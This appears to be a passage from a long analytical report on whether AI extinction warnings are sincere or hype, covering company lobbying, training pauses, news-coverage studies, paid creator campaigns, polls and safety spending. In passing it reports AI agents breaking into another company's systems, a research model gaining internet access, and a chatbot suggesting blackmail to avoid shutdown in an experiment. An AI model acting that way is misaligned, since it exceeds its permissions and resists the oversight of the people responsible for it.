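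Amodei's record is also uneven. In January 2026 he published an essay on AI's risks that criticised people who think about them "in a quasi-religious way". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. An interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year played down existential risk and hardly touched on alignment, according to the review *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. If Amodei were using the threat of extinction to raise his company's share price, he would presumably have mentioned it more often.

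Anthropic's critics have a better case about September, since the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Its content fits a blunder better. A company that wanted to advertise its power might say that its models were dangerous in the wrong hands, but it would have no reason to add that it didn't know how to control the next ones. The events also began when an employee resigned and accused the company of recklessness, which Anthropic is unlikely to have arranged.

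### Who had something to lose?

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have begun to own his shares outright, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if his warning made AI companies look more valuable. But he had accused OpenAI too of gambling with people's lives, and staying at Anthropic for two more months would have been a far more dependable way to make money.

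His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that his predictions are accurate, or even that Anthropic had behaved badly. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Hubinger, Marks and Nanda kept their jobs, so they gave up less by speaking than Coxon did. People outside the companies are a better check on whether insiders exaggerate. Hinton had left Google before he gave his estimates of extinction risk, Russell has spent his career at a university, and Wiener wrote in 1960, before these companies existed. If people at AI companies were exaggerating for money, we would expect informed people without that incentive to be much less worried. Some, such as Jordan and Mitchell, are. But Hinton does not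 find Hubinger's estimate unreasonable, and anyone who ignores every statement from the companies still has to explain why so many people outside them agree.

Companies also have a legal reason to tell investors about serious risks, because shareholders can sue if they leave one out. Anthropic planned to warn buyers of its shares that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post. Such a warning is a more formal commitment than a post on X. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so the plan shows that Anthropic considered the danger worth disclosing, not that it considered the danger likely.

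### Lobbying for and against rules

Lobbying is more revealing than essays because it shows which rules a company wants when a legislature might pass them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI, which tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

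That bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the biggest companies and spared most start-ups. If the big companies had been warning about AI to get rules that kept out small competitors, they would have had less reason to fight a law that left those competitors alone. Their opposition better fits Kayser-Bril's theory that companies talk about distant dangers so that governments will accept voluntary promises instead of laws.

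Anthropic has taken a different position. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that his company had so far focused on transparency laws, limits on chip exports and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. In a second essay on pacing, from November 2026, he wanted any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that he also argued that companies that follow the rules should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness.

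Kayser-Bril's theory is that AI companies are trying to avoid responsibility for present harms. Amodei's programme would leave Anthropic liable for those harms, which is evidence against applying the theory to Anthropic. Other parts of the programme suit the company better. Limits on chip exports hold back Chinese competitors. Karpf adds that Amodei wants the government to make the whole industry adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more.

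Karpf also doubts that one of the main proposals would work. Amodei wants outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, to work inside each company with access like an employee's, and has promised to let them into Anthropic without waiting for a law. He compares them to the supervisors stationed in some banks. Karpf says bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose enormous fines. He expects that evaluators who depend on the company for access, and earn a fifth of what its employees earn, will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says even sincere people shouldn't design their own oversight.

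### Pausing, racing and going public

OpenAI has stopped some of its work at least twice. On 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also said in September it was holding back a model more powerful than the ones it had released.

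These pauses must have cost money, and a company that did not believe in the danger would have had less reason to accept the cost. But together they lasted about 25 days, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI also had other reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, which exposed it to lawsuits and investigations, and its safety policy committed it to pausing if a model reached the "critical" level of risk. Between the two pauses, it released GPT-6 Astra and promoted it as a "generational leap".

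Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that week that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". That wording still allows for continuing at maximum speed for a while. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said the companies' idea of pacing the frontier was "don't speed up a lot", and that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much depends on everyone slowing down together.

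Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came in its dispute with the Pentagon. By September the Defense Department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company's models, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic could have avoided this by dropping its demands. The dispute was about military use, not extinction, but it shows that the company will sometimes give up business for a safety principle. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead at many points. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its business, but says that at other times it doesn't.

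In September, Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public," and on 19 November Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Karpf concludes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei would presumably reply that a careful company needs money to stay at the front of the field. Anthropic would be expected to go public in either case, so the offering isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

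### Why people build what they fear

Amodei says that others will build AI anyway, in answer to the many people who can't believe that anyone would build a machine they expected might kill them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he writes that staying out of the field would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He argues that a careful company at the front can show that safe practices are compatible with commercial success and push its competitors to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI.

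Whether the argument works depends on how much risk the extra competition adds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. A careful developer that expects to take the lead has a reason to join the race, since its lead would halve the risk, but another strong competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the extra competition adds 5 percentage points, the total is 15 per cent and joining still helps. If it adds 12, the total is 22 per cent and joining makes things worse.

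Nobody knows the size of competition's effect, but the industry's history suggests it is large. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with AI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start a company that would put more emphasis on safety. Musk later founded xAI, saying he wanted a safer alternative to both Google and OpenAI. Each of them argued that the world would be better off with his company in the race, and each added another competitor. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's "race to the top" also encourages others to race to superintelligence, and that the "top" is still nowhere near safe enough to make up for that.

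The argument for joining may therefore be wrong, and it is certainly convenient for people who would like to run an AI company, but they can still sincerely believe it. People who fear AI and reject the argument become professors, campaigners or former employees, as Coxon did, rather than heads of AI companies. The frightened people who remain in charge are the ones who found a reason to build, so the fact that they are building is almost no evidence of whether their fear is real.

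The belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful also explains why people who profit from AI are so often sincere when they warn about it. It gives people reason to invest, to work very long hours for a start-up, and to be afraid. Someone who holds it strongly is more likely both to found a successful AI company and to worry about what the company is making. Such an executive would warn the public sincerely and benefit from the warning without having planned that benefit.

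It would be more informative if a company did something that a frightened executive would do and a cynical one would not, such as keeping a finished model unreleased long enough to lose its lead, or supporting a law that would hurt it more than its competitors. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon are small steps of this kind. But OpenAI resumed training within two weeks each time, and when Anthropic sold its shares in November, it was still one of the leaders in the race that Amodei wanted to slow down.

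## How far have the press and paid campaigns spread the worry?

Only a small part of the news about AI concerns human extinction, but bursts of attention in spring 2023 and September 2026 brought the idea to a very large audience. Most Americans now tell pollsters they see at least some risk of it. Journalists and paid campaigners have helped spread the worry far beyond the scientists who first raised it, so this part of the media-hype claim is true. It is harder to measure how much they have contributed.

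### How much AI news is about extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) conducted the broadest study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles that reported some harm or risk from AI and sort the harms into types. It identified 16,312 such articles, each of which could count under several types.

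| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as bias and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These are shares of the articles about harm, not of all AI news. The team started with 42,853 articles on AI, and only about 1,180 of them, fewer than 3 per cent, mentioned an existential risk.

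GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of the items in a plainly wrong category when the researchers checked its sorting against their own on a test sample. They kept only the categories in which it had found at least 70 per cent of the items they had found themselves. If it missed 30 per cent of the existential risks and reported no false ones, the true share would be about 10 per cent instead of 7, still far below the share for jobs and deception.

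A more serious problem is that the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it looked for, mostly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented. The figure is an average over nearly three years, so it could hide a much higher share in spring 2023. It also gives every article the same weight, although a magazine cover about the end of humanity reaches many more people than a paragraph at the bottom of a business story.

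The same researchers sorted a similar collection from six countries differently in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They put extinction in a wider category for unsafe or faulty AI systems, which 20 per cent of the American articles about harm mentioned. That figure is an upper limit for extinction, because the category also covers problems such as chatbots with guardrails that users can easily get round. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about those everyday failures, while right-leaning ones wrote more about AI destroying humanity or escaping its control. In the 27-country study, too, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often (in 9.1 per cent of articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets).

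Extinction may get more space on opinion pages than on news pages. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. They found 74 and classified them by hand. Eleven (15 per cent) were mainly about long-term risk, which included hypothetical dangers as well as existential ones. Another 31 were mainly about short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, and 32 were not mainly about risk.

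Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, people from industry wrote one, and the two groups wrote the other two together. The academics included economists, philosophers and a mathematician who wrote four of the pieces, but no computer scientists. The Swedish researchers conclude that a few academics from other fields were drawing attention to existential risk while most were not. This somewhat supports critics who say that the people who talk most about extinction don't build AI. But the sample is tiny, and Sweden seems to differ from North America, where Hinton, Bengio and Russell all work in computer science.

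Studies disagree about whether AI news is too gloomy or too cheerful. According to Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a review of 30 published studies found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI. But in a study of British headlines from early 2023, only 13 per cent were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. Both findings could be right, since the press was unusually nervous about AI when the British headlines were written. The headlines were also about many kinds of danger. Columbia Journalism Review quotes one from the period about a "scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you", which is alarming but is not about extinction.

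*Less hype, more drama*, a study by researchers from Manchester and Groningen, examined AI coverage in an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023. It found the coverage more critical than complaints about hype suggest, with a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability". Readers could learn from such coverage that AI was coming whatever anyone did, but not whether it would be good or bad for them.

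Together, the studies don't support the claim that the press has been preoccupied with extinction. If editors have consistently exaggerated anything, it is more likely to be how much money AI will make.

### What set off the surges of attention?

The surge of 2023 followed several events in quick succession. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the letter asking for a pause came about a week later. At the end of the month, Time published an article by Yudkowsky that called for AI development to be shut down. Hinton's departure from Google became public at the start of May, and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared on 30 May.

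An adviser to the British prime minister said that AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Afterwards, on 8 June, a researcher at the University of Nottingham searched a newspaper database for articles on AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000. That count doesn't show what share of AI news the articles made up. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by November politicians were discussing the subject in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

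Journalists were mostly reacting to what researchers, companies and campaigners had done, which seems to be usual for AI coverage. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 24,827 news articles about generative AI from 2018 to November 2023 and found that coverage jumped around major breakthroughs and policy debates. Reporters could hardly have ignored one of the most famous scientists in the field leaving Google and saying he was frightened.

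But editors still chose how much space to give the story and how to present it, and they had a reason to choose the frightening version. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied coverage of technology for two decades, gives examples of such stories drawing many readers. A Guardian journalist reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on best-case scenarios. An essay warning about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared. These are anecdotes about successful articles, and they leave out frightening ones that flopped. Still, they make it plausible that media companies are among those that benefit from talk of existential risk, as *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) claims.

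The surge of September 2026 started inside the AI companies, with Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate, a few weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Coxon's posts spread widely on X, so many people could read his warning directly rather than through the press. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The question didn't mention extinction, so some of these people may have followed only the argument about regulation.

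### Does money shape the coverage?

Weiss-Blatt argues that the press has missed the most important part of the story, which is who pays for the warnings. She traces them to effective altruism and to the rationality movement, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason better. She holds three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She adds that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, but that journalists still treat it as a small non-profit. She wants journalists to report who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the person's work, but she doesn't ask them to reject the warnings.

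That request is reasonable, and money did help create the news of 2023. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter that began the surge, and it could afford to. But its donors paid for an organisation that could collect signatures, which doesn't mean they paid for the signatories' opinions. Weiss-Blatt's own examples also suggest a simpler explanation for the coverage. If frightening articles attract five times as many readers, newspapers have a reason to print them even without donors.

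Some donors pay for journalism directly. Moskovitz's foundation has supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms. The center says its donors have no control over what the reporters write. That rule can protect individual stories, but a grant may still affect which subjects a newsroom has the staff to cover. Testing this would require comparing these reporters' work with that of colleagues on the same desk.

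The evidence that money spreads the message is much stronger for online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that groups concerned with catastrophic risk from AI began recruiting people with large audiences on YouTube and TikTok. The Future of Life Institute started a programme for this in 2025. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

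The British group ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid another creator to make with it received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. Almost nobody was looking for ControlAI's message, so it reached nearly all of this audience by paying other channels.

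The conditions attached to the money vary. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California for about a dozen experienced creators, required 60 per cent of their output during the programme to be about AI's effects on society. It didn't require them to reach a particular conclusion, and a video about automation at work counted as much as one about catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about AI and jobs. Some of the videos that the safety groups fund cover topics such as how fast AI is improving, without mentioning the groups' worst fears.

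SciShow's Hank Green doesn't seem to have adopted his sponsor's opinion. He told the newspaper that he wanted to show viewers a variety of views, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with critics of AI hype. But his viewers saw an episode that ControlAI paid for, and they may not share his doubts.

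The most obvious exaggeration in the Inquirer's account had more to do with attracting viewers than with donors. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. Spartz told an audience of creators that stories about AI disaster appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion". This is a clear example of hype in how one person presented an experiment, but it has no bearing on whether the experiment was sound.

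Opponents of the safety groups also fund campaigns. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have backed super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The best known, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These groups call people who fear extinction "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI and has started his own super PAC.

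At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's programme for creators would cost $1.2 million a year, less than an eightieth of that sum. This comparison understates the campaigners' spending, because the institute spends money on many other things and is only one of several groups. Super PACs also have a different aim. They mostly try to elect politicians who will regulate AI lightly, and their advertisements for candidates need not mention AI. But anyone who thinks that money has distorted the debate should count the spending on both sides, and the companies can afford to spend far more than the campaigners.

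The payments to creators are also too recent to explain the surge of 2023. Before paying creators, the same donors had spent about a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince universities, governments and other elite institutions. The safety groups turned to the general public only after seeing how little it shared their priorities. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI.

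### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

The editors of Nature and many researchers have argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

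The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news stories in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how big their impact would be.

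Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. Their ratings of present harms also rose, when they should have fallen if the distraction claim were right. The increase was 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

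The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual significance threshold about three would look like real effects by luck alone. The one result that favours the distraction claim, from the second experiment, just missed that threshold after correction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. When they repeated the question in a larger third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from chance.

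In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The researchers conclude that warnings of extinction don't reduce concern about present harms, and there is good evidence that this is true of individual readers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Fabrizio Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

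However, the distraction claim is mainly about institutions, and the experiments tested individual readers. A reader can rate both kinds of danger highly, but a newspaper has limited space and a parliament has limited time, so they may have to choose between them. The participants also read a few short texts once, while critics worry about the effect of months of coverage.

After the surge of 2023, institutions seem to have paid attention to present harms as well as catastrophic risks. Bruinsma and colleagues found that in Sweden, the number of opinion pieces about short-term risks rose more steeply after ChatGPT's release than the number about long-term risks. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Two days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned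 present harms. At the Bletchley Park summit that same week, however, most of the discussions of risk were about catastrophes.

The critics predicted that talk of extinction would push other harms aside, but at the height of the fear those harms were getting more attention than before. Allaham and colleagues counted seven times as many articles about societal risks as about existential ones. This doesn't prove that talk of extinction took no attention away from other harms. Interest in AI was growing overall, and present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

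### What does the public believe?

Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks after Coxon resigned, and the results depend a good deal on the questions. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico of 2,064 adults on 13 to 15 September. Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. The pollsters did not ask what respondents meant by "moderate", which could be 1 per cent for one person and 30 per cent for another.

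Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is a weak statement to agree with, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still be somewhat concerned about the possibility. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

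Other polls asked about related subjects. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though such harm need not mean extinction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. In late September, 64 per cent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and a quarter said at about the right pace. People can want slower development because they fear for their jobs, so not all of the 64 per cent should be counted as afraid of extinction.

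Many members of the public, like many AI researchers, accept that an AI catastrophe is possible when asked, but few in either group put it first when they compare it with other dangers. Headlines that report only how many people think a catastrophe is possible make the fear look more pressing than it is for most people.

It isn't clear how much September's coverage changed people's minds. In the Reuters poll, the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Fear of extinction in particular may have risen more, but to know that we would need answers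 to the same question from before and after the surge in coverage.

Differences in fear between political groups also don't closely match their exposure to frightening articles. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones between 2022 and 2024. In September 2026, however, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll for The Economist the same month, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Trump's dismissal of the danger probably explains part of this, since people seem to take their opinions about AI from politicians they trust as well as from the news.

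People in the Politico poll were also less cynical about the warnings than many commentators. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. But most people have no way of knowing what executives believe, so this result is evidence of public trust rather than of the executives' sincerity.

Even if public fear rose and fell with the number of frightening articles, that would show that the press can frighten the public, but not where scientists got their views. When newspaper reports of a disease outbreak frighten readers, it doesn't follow that virologists learned of the virus from the newspapers. Scientists, reporters and the public may also all be reacting to the same event, as they did to the release of ChatGPT, which helped change Bengio's mind and sent journalists looking for AI stories in the same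 few months.

ESPAI's results also count against the idea that scientists got their fear from the press, because the median estimate did not rise with the publicity of 2023. Worried scientists give different reasons from those in the headlines, too. Hinton talks about how copies of a network share what they have learned, and Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to disable its off switch.

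The coverage may have made scientists more willing to speak about the risk. The organisers of the 2023 statement wanted to make it easier for researchers to voice a worry that many had kept to themselves, and a widely covered subject is less embarrassing to raise with colleagues. Some of the increase in public warnings since then may therefore come from researchers who were already worried but had become less afraid of looking foolish.

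## How much is spent on AI safety compared with capabilities?

Charitable funders gave about $500 million to AI safety in 2025. OpenAI alone spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, most of it presumably to make its models more capable. Safety's share is small however people measure it, ranging from less than 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent. The lowest figures come from comparing grants with the cost of data centres, and the highest from comparing numbers of research papers.

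The meaning of "safety" also varies. The charities mostly use it to mean preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. Counts of employees and papers often include everyday problems too, such as chatbots that users can trick into giving dangerous instructions.

### Grants from charities and governments

The largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it helped pay for ESPAI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

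The table gives rough figures for the main funders. Those for 2026 are plans and estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
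| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

Including a few smaller funds, the total is about $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice, because funders also give to one another. The estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, assumes it will move as much money in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people in its programme.

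The 2026 total also overstates what safety researchers will spend that year, since many large grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving committed $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems from doing harm. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had told the AI companies that they should slow down.

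Governments have contributed less than charities. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the task force that became its AI Security Institute. Canada promised a similar institute C$50 million over five years, and the American one started with about $10 million. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million over two years for research on safe learning systems, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. Even if Britain had spent its £100 million in a single year, these commitments would have totaled only about $150 million a year. Budgets have probably grown since then, but they would have to be several times larger to match charitable spending.

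### Safety staff inside the companies

AI companies employ many of the best-known safety researchers, so grants are only part of total safety spending. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compared the companies' staffing with their statements about safety, and described investment in safety roles as "looking like a rounding error" beside the money that goes into making AI more powerful.

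Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's column. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about 3.4 per cent worked on safety. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, while xAI reportedly had two or three.

Mentat points out that the count does not define what a safety role is. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff do different jobs, and only some of them work on anything related to extinction. But the 11,000 employees also include salespeople, lawyers and accountants. If only half of the 11,000 worked on AI itself, the safety staff would be nearly 7 per cent of that half.

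In 2023, rough estimates put the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture at between 25 and 95 people in total, or 1 to 3 per cent of about 3,200 employees. Those estimates covered a narrower kind of work and a slightly different set of companies, but they suggest that safety teams have since grown a lot, mostly because the companies have grown.

That growth may not keep up with overall hiring. Days after Olson's column appeared, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce within the year, so its safety staff would also have to nearly double to keep the same share.

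### What companies spend on capabilities

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, more than its revenue in each year. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the audited figures and published them in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified them, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026).

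TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's 2025 research spending went to Microsoft. Most of that was probably for computing power, which makes it hard to estimate safety spending from Olson's headcount. If each of OpenAI's 200 safety employees cost $1 million a year, a generous assumption, they would cost $200 million, or about 1 per cent of the research budget. If they also used 5 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI bought from Microsoft for research, the total would rise to about $730 million, or 3.8 per cent. Safety's share of the budget therefore depends more on computing power than on the number of employees, and the published figures don't show how OpenAI divides its computing power.

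Anthropic's figures are harder to use. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That spending covered both training new models and answering customers' questions, and only the training belongs in a comparison of safety with capabilities research.

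The same problem is much bigger with data centres. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is about $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. But the companies also use their buildings and equipment for online shopping, web search, email, video and advertising. Even the chips they buy for AI are used much of the time to serve customers, and safety researchers also use some of them.

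### Why the ratios differ by a factor of a hundred

| Safety | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025, $500 million | Four companies' capital spending in 2026, $740 billion | 0.07% |
| Grants in 2026, $1.8 billion | The same | 0.24% |
| Grants in 2025, $500 million | OpenAI's research and development in 2025, $19.18 billion | 2.6% |
| Safety staff at four AI companies, 373 | All their staff, over 11,000 | 3.4% |
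| Safety papers at two conferences in 2026, 999 | All accepted papers, 11,979 | 8.3% |

The highest share in the table is about 120 times the lowest, but all the figures could be accurate. The lowest compares one year's grants with the next year's construction spending, and it leaves out companies' own spending on safety. Comparing 2025 grants with 2025 capital spending would give 0.12 per cent. The 2.6 per cent figure is also an odd comparison, because it sets several charities' grants against one company's research budget.

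Safety's share of AI research looks larger when measured by people or papers than by spending, because those counts ignore what each person or paper costs. A headcount treats a safety researcher who studies a finished model the same as an engineer who helps train the next one. But the engineer's work may need hundreds of times as much computing power, which is where most of the money goes.

Research budgets are a better comparison than data centres for judging how companies and donors divide their efforts. Suppose the leading AI companies together spend three times as much on research as OpenAI did in 2025, or about $58 billion. Grants, government programmes and $1 million for each of Olson's 373 employees add up to about $1 billion, or 1.8 per cent of that. Including computing power for safety research would raise the share, perhaps to several per cent, but companies would have to spend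 about $5 billion a year on it to reach 10 per cent.

### Safety research in print

Safety's share of publications has risen faster. Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent of those accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019, 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. These figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts.

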